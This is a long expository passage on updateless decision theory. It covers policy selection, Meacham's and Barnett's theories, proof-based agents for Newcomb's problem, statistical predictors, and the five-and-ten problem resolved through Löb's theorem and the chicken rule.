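*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* gives a more practical example, in which copies of an AI are building a project spread out under water, where radio works badly. Each copy can figure out which plan is best for all of them and do its own part, without swimming back to a meeting place to agree on who does what.

This works because the copies share both their code and their goals. Dai also considered a harder game, in which two otherwise identical agents have different preferences. Both get nothing if they make the same choice; otherwise one gets 5 and the other gets 4, depending on who chose which. The agents rank the two good outcomes in opposite orders, so neither mapping is best for both, and Dai saw no principled way for them to decide.

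### The number of policies

The number of mappings from observations to actions is the number of possible actions raised to the power of the number of possible observations. With two actions, two observations give 2² = 4 mappings, and twenty observations give more than a million.

The number of policies grows even faster if the agent acts repeatedly, because its input at each step is the whole history of what it has seen. With |O| possible observations and |A| possible actions at each of n steps, there are roughly |O|ⁿ histories and |A| to the power |O|ⁿ policies. If there are two of each, then over five steps the agent could have to act after any of 31 histories, which gives 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. Over ten steps there are about 10³⁰⁸ policies, while UDT 1.0 would still compare only two actions at each point.

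*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* argues that no general shortcut can do much better than checking every policy. For any policy, one can invent an environment that rewards that policy and punishes every other, so a search that skips a policy might miss the only good one. The agent would also need a huge amount of information before it began, because its prior has to cover how each environment would respond to each policy.

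The search is easier when total utility is a sum of parts that each depend on only one of the agent's answers, because the agent can then choose each answer separately and still arrive at the best policy. Dai's example of drawing balls from an urn works this way, since each stated probability affects only its own part of the score. The $10/$20 game can't be divided up, because the payoff depends on the pair of answers. UDT 1.1 defines the right choice but doesn't give a practical way to find it in problems much larger than these games.

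### Would a better mathematical intuition be enough?

A good enough mathematical intuition might lead UDT 1.0 to the right choices without any repair. In the discussion of Dai's post, one commenter argued that this was so for the game with two copies. He proposed three conditions on the intuition:

1. It is certain what would follow from each answer.
2. Each copy actually gets the utility it expects.
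3. If someone reached in and changed one copy's answer, the result would be what the intuition had predicted for that answer.

He worked through the cases and found that any intuition that meets all three conditions makes the copies give different answers, even though none of the conditions assumes that they should.

In an earlier attempt, the commenter had simply written down an intuition that led to the right result. Nesov called that cheating, because one could use the same method to "prove" that an agent makes the worst possible choice. He objected to the new argument as well. He replied that the intuition is supposed to be a general algorithm that works out consequences from the world programs, so nobody can choose its outputs for a particular game. Nothing in this game favours "A on 1, B on 2" over the reverse, so Nesov thought the intuition should be uncertain, which the first condition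 forbids. He allowed that it might still lean slightly one way, which could be enough for the copies to coordinate.

The commenter's argument also doesn't carry over to the $10/$20 game. Suppose S returns "$10" on both inputs and the intuition assigns this probability 1. Each self expects $10 and gets it. Each also correctly expects that switching to $20 would leave it with nothing. All three conditions hold, but the agent has missed the $20. The conditions guarantee only a Nash equilibrium. That is enough in Dai's game, where every equilibrium in which the copies make definite choices is also a best outcome, but here one of the two equilibria is worse than the other. The commenter himself doubted that his conditions would be enough in general. UDT 1.0 could still succeed if the intuition linked the two selves' answers in the right way, but Dai's description of the intuition doesn't ensure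 this, so the repair is needed.

### Updating is one choice and dependence is another

The $10/$20 game doesn't test whether an agent should update. An updateful agent that sees heads and treats its other self's answer as fixed also compares 10p with 20(1 − p). If it chose between whole mappings instead, it would take $20 even after conditioning on heads, because both answers affect its payoff in the world it sees.

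An agent can therefore choose between policies without being updateless. In the mugging, an agent that compared policies but conditioned on tails still refused to pay. The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli discuss in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that compares policies after seeing the million takes both boxes, because "take both" then scores $1,001,000 and "take one box if the million is there" scores $1,000,000.

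MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by whether the agent is updateful or updateless, and by the kind of dependence between choice and outcome it considers, which can be evidential (as in EDT), causal (as in CDT) or functional. In a functional theory, the agent supposes that its source code gives a different result everywhere it runs, so an identical twin's policy changes along with its own.

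The two dimensions give six theories, which make these choices:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential (EDT) | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateful causal (CDT) | both | both | defect |
| Updateful functional | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
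| Updateless functional (FDT) | one box | one box | cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent's choice depends entirely on whether it updates on what it sees. Updating makes no difference in the game against a twin, because neither player observes anything before choosing. The result there depends on which kind of dependence the theory counts. Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because its policy physically affects the predictor's forecast, but it defects against its twin because its policy has no physical effect on the twin's.

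UDT itself is harder to classify. abramdemski and JoshuaFox describe it as closer to EDT, and quote Nate Soares as saying that Dai hopes to get its counterfactuals by conditioning on probabilities for uncertain logical facts. MacDermott and colleagues agree that Dai intended an evidential theory, but they prefer to group UDT with FDT because UDT and updateless EDT seem to give different answers about smoking in the gene example. They acknowledge that neither UDT nor FDT has a formal definition precise enough to settle the matter.

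The grouping affects what an agent would need to know. An evidential agent can learn from how similar agents have fared, while a causal agent needs something like a randomised trial in which an outsider assigns the policies. An FDT agent would need to know what would happen if its source code gave a different result everywhere, and nobody has shown, even in principle, how it could learn this. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT outside a few disputed problems.

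Their table also simplifies FDT by treating it as choosing a whole rule. In Yudkowsky and Soares's original version, the agent chooses only what its decision function returns for the present observation. That version is updateless, but like UDT 1.0, it can end up with only $10 in the coin game.

### Meacham's strategies

Philosophers have arrived at similar theories by asking what agents lose when they can't bind themselves. Meacham discusses an example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, first a half, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10.

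Eve treats her decisions about the pieces as independent. Whatever she does about the others, accepting any one piece gives her a little more apple and won't by itself change whether she accepts infinitely many. She therefore accepts every piece and ends up with −9. Eve has the same kind of trouble as the agent with the coin, even without a predictor, because she makes each choice while taking her other choices as given.

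Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame the result on Eve's inability to bind herself, not on standard decision theory. Meacham argues that an Eve who could bind herself would have more options and so would face a different problem, and that doing well in that problem doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in the original one.

His alternative is for the agent to act as it would have bound itself to act. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns an act to every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's current credences (its degrees of belief), its utilities and the available acts. The agent follows the strategy, CS, with the highest value of

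CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where w ranges over possible worlds, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. Meacham's draft calls this committal expected utility, and later discussions call it cohesive expected utility. The colon can stand for either causal or evidential dependence, so Meacham takes a position on updating and leaves the other question open. New evidence still affects what the agent does, because its current credences help determine which act the strategy prescribes. Eve has no single best strategy, since accepting one more piece is always slightly better as long as the total stays finite. Meacham lets her settle for one that is good enough, such as taking the first 100 pieces.

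Meacham's theory closely resembles UDT 1.1, but its prior is harder to specify. Dai's agent has its prior weights built in. For a human being, Meacham considers using the first credences she ever had, the credences she ought to have with no evidence, or those of an ideal person in her situation. He also offers a version for someone who doesn't know her initial credences, which averages over what they might have been.

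One objection to Meacham's theory is that it is unreasonable to act on credences one no longer holds. Meacham replies that this objection assumes what it needs to prove if "reasonable" just means "recommended by standard decision theory". He thinks we should choose between the theories by seeing which gives more intuitive answers across cases. This is a fair answer to the charge that his theory is irrational by definition, but it won't persuade someone whose intuition is to refuse to pay Omega in the mugging.

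Meacham acknowledges another drawback of his theory. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under his theory she should go, even though she believes she will probably drink once she is there. The same worry applies to UDT 1.1 when it evaluates a mapping by assuming that the agent will follow it everywhere.

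### Policy-based causal decision theory

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, develops a causal theory that tries to avoid this problem. It values an act a by

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(policy = "take a in this problem")) × U(o)

where o ranges over outcomes and "do" means setting the policy and following its physical effects. The agent treats two policies as the same if they prescribe the same act in the problem it now faces.

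Barnett's test case is a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who registered last year gets $100 off, but the agent can't remember whether it registered and assigns probability p to having done so. Signing up is worth 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars, so it is worthwhile only if p is above one half. The best complete plan was to register and then sign up, for a gain of $50. An agent that carried out its part of that plan would sign up even if it had almost certainly forgotten to register. Barnett's agent instead stays uncertain about last year and compares only signing up with not signing up.

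This solution has a drawback in the $10/$20 game. Barnett counts what the agent has observed as part of the decision problem, so seeing heads and seeing tails are two different problems. A policy of taking $20 on heads therefore doesn't settle what the agent does on tails, and the agent again takes $10 if it thinks its other self is more than 2/3 likely to do so. To rule this out, the agent would have to compare complete plans, but in the gym case that means assuming it kept to the plan last year.

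Barnett also rejects Meacham's use of initial credences, which are hard to specify without being arbitrary. Barnett thinks Newcomb's problem requires the agent to reason from an earlier time, but with the evidence it has now. Still, policy-based CDT does not condition on some observations, and Barnett considers this essential for handling predictors and simulations correctly.

Since the theory counts only physical effects, it needs a physical location for the agent's policy. Barnett locates it in the earliest physical system that carries out the agent's decision procedure, which for an AI would be its original source code. If a twin runs on a copy of that code, the agent's policy is a cause of what the twin does, so the agent has a causal reason to cooperate. Under the updateless CDT in MacDermott and colleagues' table, the agent defects because the policy is located later, after the shared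 code has produced a separate policy for each twin. One could also locate the policy earlier than the source code, since under determinism the initial state of the universe already settles it. Barnett stops at the source code because the initial state doesn't carry out the decision procedure, and an agent doesn't control whatever caused it to have that procedure.

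## Newcomb's problem as a program: how a deterministic agent considers its options

An agent that chooses a whole policy still faces the hardest step of Dai's procedure, which is working out what would happen under policies it will never follow. Dai left this step to a mathematical intuition he didn't specify. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, replaced the intuition with a search for mathematical proofs. One could write his agent in any ordinary programming language, and it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

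### Two programs and no uncertainty

World() is a program that takes no input and returns a number, the utility of the way things turn out. Agent() also takes no input, and it returns a number that stands for an action. World() runs Agent() somewhere along the way. Neither program uses chance, and the agent can read the code of both. With 1 for taking the opaque box alone and 2 for taking both boxes, Newcomb's problem looks like this, in plainer notation than Slepnev's:

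```
World():
    clear = 1,000
    if Agent() = 2:
        opaque = 0
    else:
        opaque = 1,000,000
    if Agent() = 2:
        return opaque + clear
    else:
        return opaque
```

The upper test of Agent() is the prediction, which decides what goes into the opaque box. The lower test is the agent's actual choice. The agent makes that choice as follows:

1. It goes through every formal proof up to some maximum length, using a standard set of axioms such as Peano arithmetic, which describes the whole numbers.
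2. It keeps each proof whose conclusion has the form "if Agent() = A, then World() = U".
3. When the search ends, it picks the largest U it has found and returns the A that goes with it.

To prove such a statement, the agent supposes a value for Agent() and follows World() line by line:

| Part of the program | Supposing Agent() = 1 | Supposing Agent() = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear box | 1,000 | 1,000 |
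| Prediction and opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Choice and value returned | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Each column amounts to a short proof. The agent only has to substitute the supposed number wherever World() calls Agent(), so it doesn't need to look at its own code. Both calls run the same program and return the same number, so neither column ends in 1,001,000. The agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1.

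Searching for proofs helps when World() depends on the agent in a way that isn't obvious, as it does with a predictor that runs different code. When the calls to Agent() are easy to see, the agent could instead replace them with a constant, run the program once for each possible constant, and choose the best. A reader suggested this, and Slepnev agreed that his method adds little in such cases. The search also avoids an endless loop. If the agent ran World() to see what happened, World() would run the agent again, whereas a search through proofs of limited length always stops.

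### Reasoning from a false supposition

Since the agent returns 1, "Agent() = 2" is a false mathematical statement, like "7 × 8 = 54". In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So "if Agent() = 2, then World() = 1,000" and "if Agent() = 2, then World() = 50,000,000" are both true. If the agent had found a proof of the second statement, it would have taken both boxes and received $1,000.

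The agent can't find such a proof, because it would act on the proof and so make the supposition true. Suppose that it finds the two proofs in the table but still returns 2. It always returns the action with the largest U, so it must also have proved "if Agent() = 2, then World() = U" for some U of at least 1,000,000. Since it returns 2, its axioms are strong enough to prove "Agent() = 2" by following the run of the program step by step. They would then imply both World() = U and World() = 1,000, which is a contradiction. So if the axioms are consistent, the agent returns 1. The supposition "Agent() = 1" is then true, and World() returns 1,000,000.

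The agent also can't discover during the search that one of its options is impossible. Nesov explains why in *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*. Suppose the agent proved "Agent() = 2" with time left in the search. It could then prove that returning 1 would lead to any utility, since anything follows from a false supposition. It would act on the proof with the highest utility and return 1, contradicting what it had proved. A consistent agent therefore never proves its own output while it is still choosing. A proof of the output exists, but it has to trace the entire search, so it is longer than any proof the search covers.

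Another reader wondered why the agent couldn't use the argument for one-boxing to predict itself. The argument depends on the axioms being consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The agent therefore can't predict that it will take one box, although an observer with stronger axioms can.

### What the argument guarantees

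Few people doubt that arithmetic is consistent, but the assumption that the agent can find the proofs it needs is more demanding. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and Slepnev called his procedure completely impractical. If the agent reaches the limit without finding a suitable proof, it has nothing to compare. Slepnev suggested that it might then return zero or pick an action at random.

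In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) remove the limit on proof length because they want to define the best choice, not write a program that anyone could run. Their agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome it tries each action in turn, and it takes the first action for which there is a proof that the action leads to that outcome. In Newcomb's problem it would start with $1,001,000 and find no proof for either action. It would then try $1,000,000, find the proof for one-boxing, and take one box. To know that no proof of any length exists, the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Even with this device, the axioms may be too weak to supply the proofs, for instance if others in the environment are searching for proofs about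 what the agent will do.

Slepnev also restricts his claim to problems he calls fair, in which the result depends only on what the agent returns, not on how the agent computed it. The agent would fail in a version of World() that inspected its code and fined it for searching for proofs, but for any agent, one can design a world that penalizes it. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to the choice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, the agent can prove that both players will do the same thing. Games between different agents are harder, and Slepnev thought that even a slight difference between the two players' payoffs would break the method.

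The argument guarantees the result only for the action that the agent takes. A reader of Slepnev's post gave the example of an agent that proves "if Agent() = 1, then World() = 5" and "if Agent() = 2, then World() = 1,000", and so returns 2. If the axioms are consistent, the agent does get 1,000, but the argument doesn't show that it would have got 5 by returning 1. The reader doubted that saying it "would have got 5" had any clear meaning beyond the fact that the agent had found a proof of the first implication.

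The same reader showed why this matters for Dai's version of the theory, which uses probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose that World() returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. A badly designed mathematical intuition assigns a probability of 99% to each of these statements:

- if Agent() = 1, then World() = 1
- if Agent() = 2, then World() = 5

The agent returns 2 and gets 5 instead of 1,000. Yet both statements are true, the first because its supposition is false and the second because World() did return 5. To be useful for making decisions, a mathematical intuition must therefore do more than assign high probabilities to true statements. Slepnev's agent avoids this problem because it finds the short proof that returning 1 yields 1,000, though misleading proofs can lead some related designs to choose badly.

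The method also fails when it is used to evaluate someone else's options. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that could return High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but whose code always returns Low. Their algorithm should identify High as the best option. But it is easy to prove that the program doesn't return Med, and therefore that "if it returns Med, the payoff is 3". If the algorithm checks Med before High, it selects Med. An agent that uses the algorithm to make its own choice avoids this mistake, by the argument from consistency. But a general account of what would happen if someone acted differently should also work for bystanders, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right basis for one.

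### Controlling a number that cannot change

World() takes no input, so its output is a constant, like the millionth digit of pi. If you replaced each call to Agent() with the agent's full code, nothing in World() would show where the agent makes its choice. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Nesov asks how an agent can control such a constant.

Nesov's answer depends on what the agent can know. There are many facts about World() that it can't work out from the code alone. Facts about its own output are unusual because it can't prove them in advance but can settle them either way by choosing. If it settles that Agent() = 1, it follows that World() = 1,000,000. "Moral argument" is Nesov's term for the proved statement that justifies a choice, such as the pair of implications in Newcomb's problem. He calls the agent's influence "ambient control" because the agent has it wherever its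 output has logical consequences, not just where it acts.

This allows for a predictor that doesn't run a copy of the agent. Nesov changes the upper test in World() to "if Predict() = 2". Predict() may look nothing like Agent(), but the agent can prove that the two programs return the same number. An agent that looked only for calls to Agent() would find one, in the lower test. It would treat Predict() as fixed and take both boxes, as a CDT agent does. Slepnev's agent needs only one more step in its proofs. If Agent() = 1, then Predict() = 1, so the opaque box holds $1,000,000. If Agent() = 2, then Predict() = 2, so the box is empty. The two final values are the same as before, so the agent takes one box.

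Nesov warns that marking the agent's choice in the description of the world can hide this connection. If the world is written as World(action), with the choice as an input and Predict() somewhere inside, the problem is the same, but the agent may think it controls only the input. He therefore recommends a description that doesn't mark the agent's influence, so that the agent has to find all the connections itself. The agent then doesn't need a list of possible worlds, or a utility for each. The world in which a one-boxing agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 appears only in that agent's proofs, and its utility function only has to describe the actual world. Nesov leaves observations out of the model, but notes that the agent could return a program that responds to them, which would be a policy in the sense of UDT 1.1.

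One of Slepnev's readers thought that the word "could" required less machinery than this. The reader argued that we can use the laws of physics to work out what would happen if things were different, just as we use the gas laws to work out what would happen to the pressure if we doubled the temperature. Another reader had once tried to build a theory of choice on this idea. He took the state of the world at the moment of decision, replaced only himself with a version that had decided differently, and used the laws of physics to work out what would follow. The result was CDT, which advises defecting against an exact duplicate.

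The objector replied that logical connections should supplement physical ones rather than replace them, because people usually learn the consequences of their actions from experience and can't deduce them. That seems right for humans, who can't read their own source code.

A causal diagram might combine the two kinds of connection by showing the agent's algorithm as a single node, with arrows to both the choice and the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein point out that someone would first have to recognise which processes in the world run that algorithm, even when the code is in another language or deliberately obscure. They would also need a rule for how a change in the algorithm affects other programs that merely correlate with it. A search for proofs finds the exact connections without a diagram, but it has trouble with looser ones.

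The agent can handle some imperfect predictors. Suppose the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, and a random error then reverses the forecast 1% of the time. World() can return the expected payoff, and the agent can prove that this is higher if it takes one box. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time because it knows the agent's age and education, the agent may be unable to prove anything about how the forecast depends on its choice.

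### Predictors that rely on statistics

Slepnev's agent takes one box because World() uses the agent's program to make the prediction. A two-boxer can reply that this assumes the connection in dispute, and that a real predictor would work differently. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes a predictor that someone could build with today's technology. It sorts participants into categories by ordinary facts, such as education or blood pressure, and bases its forecast on how often earlier participants in the same category took one box. Neal works through many examples in which the predictor is right 70% of the time, well above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT start to disagree. If participants don't know too much about the categories, they can't guess the forecast before choosing, and their choice remains good evidence of what is in the box.

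Neal argues that they should take both boxes, and builds up to this through simpler problems. He starts with the smoking problem, where the common cause is now a lesion. Nearly everyone agrees that one should smoke in this case. He then supposes that the lesion affects which decision rule people follow instead of how much they want to smoke, and finds no good reason to change the answer. His next case is an impersonal Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone and the opaque box holds the million only if most people in the population would take one box. Participants learn that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which.

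Someone who considers herself typical of this population, and has no other information, can treat her own choice as evidence of what most people would choose. If she takes one box, she should be 80% confident that most people would too. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

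Sorting people into categories makes the predictor more accurate, but Neal thinks the reasoning stays the same. One-boxers are richer on average because they mostly belong to categories in which one-boxing is common. Within any category, two-boxers do better. When a one-boxer asks a two-boxer "why aren't you rich?", the two-boxer can answer that she belonged to the wrong category.

Neal then puts the question to supporters of FDT, who have often put it to defenders of CDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account of FDT, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so the agent's decision function appears in both the prediction and the choice. A predictor that uses categories has no such model. If FDT therefore recommends two-boxing, its followers also leave with less money than the one-boxers, and the question counts against FDT as much as against CDT. If FDT still recommends one-boxing, the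 agent has to imagine that earlier participants would have chosen differently too, which Neal considers extravagant.

A defender of UDT could accept two-boxing here, for the same reason that AlephNeil's UDT agent smokes. If nothing in the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure, the box is equally likely to be full under either policy, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. On this view, a fair comparison of winnings looks at what one agent would get under different policies, not at what different groups win on average. This reply is reasonable, but it means defenders can no longer argue for one-boxing just by pointing to the rich one-boxers. They first have to show that the prediction depends on the agent's procedure, and UDT still lacks a general account of such dependence.

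The defender might also question whether the forecast is really independent of the agent's procedure, since some of the earlier participants may have reasoned much as the agent does. Suppose that switching to one-boxing, together with everything that logically depends on the switch, raises the probability of a full box by d. The switch gains d × $1,000,000 on average and costs $1,000, so it is worthwhile if d is more than 0.001. Even a weak connection could therefore change the answer. Slepnev's method can't measure such a connection because it relies on proofs, and a rough similarity between two people's reasoning doesn't give it anything to prove.

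### Predictors that simulate the participant

Neal thinks that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate about human beings only by simulating their thoughts in detail. He assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which such a simulation would be conscious. A participant then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice puts $1,000,000 in the real person's box. With even odds, one-boxing has an expected causal benefit of

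½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing as well, and Neal concludes that FDT is superfluous in the very case that suits it best.

This defence of CDT relies on assumptions that Slepnev's agent doesn't need. The participant has to believe that she might be the simulation, and as the simulation she has to care what the real person receives. Neal accepts that, under CDT, someone who lacked this concern should still take both boxes, though he doubts that such indifference is coherent. A defender of UDT would also point out that Nesov's Predict() might compute the agent's answer without running anything like the agent. The agent could then be sure that it wasn't a simulation. An agent following CDT would then take both boxes, while Slepnev's agent would still take one.

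Neal could answer that nobody has such a shortcut for predicting human beings. He also notes that a predictor could easily copy a participant that was an AI running on an ordinary computer, but sets that case aside as a different problem. Defenders of UDT can accept his advice about purely statistical predictors, and they agree with him about simulations, though for different reasons. The remaining disagreement is about predictors that can prove what a program will do without creating a second subject who might be making the choice.

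Neal also describes a case in which it is slightly better to randomise. Suppose that the predictor runs three imperfect simulations and follows the majority, and that the real and simulated participants each take one box with probability p. The expected payoff is

1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

which is highest when p is about 0.99983, and is then eight cents more than the payoff from always taking one box. Neal takes this as evidence against the idea that a person and her simulations must all make the same choice. But an updateless agent that could choose a probability as its policy would arrive at the same figure, since the formula averages over everything that the policy affects.

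### Teaching everyone the same theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers often call one decision theory better than another without explaining what they mean by "better". He proposes that the better theory is the one that would give the highest average payoff if a policy-maker could get a whole population to follow it, perhaps through education.

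To apply the test, he writes Newcomb's problem as a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes and an independent random term. The predictor uses traits such as age and education, along with signs of the agent's decision theory, which might include eye movements or brain activity. The agent's act depends on its traits, its theory and its beliefs. It has no effect on the prediction, which comes earlier. The payoff is

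U = xA + z(1 − Y)

where x is the small sum and z the large one. A is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if it takes one, and Y is 1 if the predictor forecast two-boxing and 0 otherwise.

Sjölander assumes that the agents have correct beliefs and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Everyone then takes both boxes under CDT and one box under EDT. Let Δ be the difference that the theory makes to the forecast, meaning the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus the same probability if everyone follows EDT. Teaching CDT gains x for each person and loses zΔ, so CDT does better only if

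Δ < x/z

With the usual payoffs, x/z is 0.001, the same threshold as for d. If the theory completely determines the forecast, EDT agents receive $1,000,000 each and CDT agents $1,000. If it has no effect on the forecast, CDT agents receive $1,000 more than EDT agents. Sjölander's own theory, in which agents maximise their personal expected payoff instead of the population's average, recommends both boxes here and scores the same as CDT. He assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they lead everyone to the same act, so any theory that makes everyone take one box scores the same as EDT. UDT would do this with a suitable predictor.

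Defenders of UDT would like that this test judges a theory by all its effects, including its effect on the prediction, but they would object that it counts only physical effects. Suppose the predictor made its forecast last year by studying a copy of the agent's program. If someone changes the agent's theory today, the forecast stays the same, so Δ is zero and the test favors CDT. But when a UDT agent considers a different output, it supposes that the predictor's copy gives that output too, so the forecast is also different in the case it considers. Sjölander's equations have no variable for the output of a program that several systems share, and adding one would bring back the difficulties that Soares and Fallenstein found with diagrams of algorithms.

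A defender of CDT could take the middle position Weirich describes, granting that one-boxing is worth teaching but still calling the act irrational.

Sjölander's model leaves out any influence of one agent on another, but one can still apply the test to Neal's impersonal problem by asking what the policy-maker should teach. Everyone gets $1,000,000 if they all take one box but only $1,000 if they all take both, so the policy-maker should teach one-boxing, even though two-boxers always do better than their one-boxing neighbours. Both calculations are correct, but Neal changes one person's choice and keeps everyone else's the same, while the policy-maker changes all the choices together. A UDT agent would change its own choice along with any others that logically depend on it, which might include hardly anyone's or almost everyone's. Without a way to tell which, UDT gives no definite advice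 here.

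## The five-and-ten problem: false conclusions about actions not taken

Slepnev's agent takes one box because its search never finds the false implications that could mislead it. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that small changes to the design remove this protection. The usual example is an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets, so it should clearly take the $10.

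### A proof that makes itself true

Demski and Garrabrant write the problem as two programs. The universe returns 10 if the agent takes the $10 and 5 if it takes the $5. The agent has the code of both programs and does the following:

1. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
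2. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5.
3. Otherwise it takes the $10.

This looks safe. The true values are x = 5 and y = 10, so one would expect the agent to find nothing in favour of the $5 and take the $10 by default. But consider this statement:

P: if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0.

If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. The first half of P would be true because the agent got 5. The second half would be true because the agent didn't take the $10, and an if-then statement is always true when its "if" part is false. Acting on P therefore makes P true. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious.

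So far we have shown only that P would be true if it had a proof. To show that it has one, we need a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Take a set of axioms such as Peano arithmetic. One might expect the axioms to prove, for every statement P, that if P has a proof then P is true, since this merely expresses trust in the axioms. By Löb's theorem, they can prove this only for statements that they can prove anyway. With □P standing for "P is provable":

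if the axioms prove □P → P, then they prove P.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Gödel showed how to build sentences of this kind in arithmetic. Assume that the axioms prove □P → P. Then they can also reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Since L amounts to "if L is provable, then P", that implication is provable too. It is also provable that L is provable, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Together these give a proof of P.
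2. So if L is provable, P is provable. By the assumption, if P is provable, P is true. Hence if L is provable, then P.
3. The last sentence is L itself, so we have now proved L.
4. L is therefore provable, and P follows from step 2.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that the axioms are consistent, so axioms that prove their own consistency also prove 0 = 1.

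In the five-and-ten problem, the argument runs like this:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent searches long enough to find the proof, so it takes the $5.
3. The universe returns 5, and both halves of P are true.
4. These steps rely only on the code of the two programs, so the agent's axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P".
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

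The logic is working correctly. The axioms are consistent, and P is true. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, since a longer search makes it more likely to find the proof.

Step 2 assumes that the proof is short enough for the search to find. The ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't guarantee this, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version for reasoners with limited time and memory. Critch also uses it to show that programs able to write proofs about each other can reach mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

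### Why valid proofs are not enough

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is slightly rigged, because it takes the $10 by default and the $5 only if it finds a proof. A fairer agent would search for proofs of what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and act on the first one it found. That agent takes the $10 here, because the proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10 is very short.

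A spurious proof can be shorter than the honest one, though. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) adds a long calculation to the part of the universe program that pays out $10. An honest proof has to work through the calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it because it relies on the agent never reaching that part of the program. If the calculation is long enough, the spurious proof is shorter and the agent takes the $5. If the universe paid nothing at the end of the calculation, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof. Dai's theory therefore can't rely on just any mathematical intuition that returns valid arguments.

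In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) traces the failure to what the agent knows about its own search. His agent has a halting oracle, so it can find out whether any statement has a proof. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one that provably follows.

Suppose the first value the agent checks is 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5. If the axioms proved that it won't take the $10, they would also prove that taking the $10 yields 0. The agent would then store 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it would take the $5. A proof that it won't take the $10 would therefore ensure that it doesn't, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

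The agent avoids the trap if it checks the highest possible payoff first for every action. If it then proved that it won't take the $10, it would store 10 as the payoff for that action and take the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this type, no other order guarantees the best result for every set of payoffs. Soares and Fallenstein's best-first search gives the same protection to an agent choosing for itself.

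### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov had already found a more direct repair, which Slepnev set out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent now proceeds like this:

1. If the axioms prove that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once.
2. Otherwise, it finds for each action a payoff that provably follows.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is the chicken rule, which the agent will never use if its axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only truths. If the axioms proved that the agent wouldn't take the $10, the agent would take it, and the proven statement would be false.

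The rule blocks the bad proof. The universe's code is enough to prove that taking the $10 yields 10. If the axioms also proved that taking it yields 0, the two results would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent would then take it immediately. A proof of P would now make P false instead of true, so the argument from Löb's theorem no longer works.

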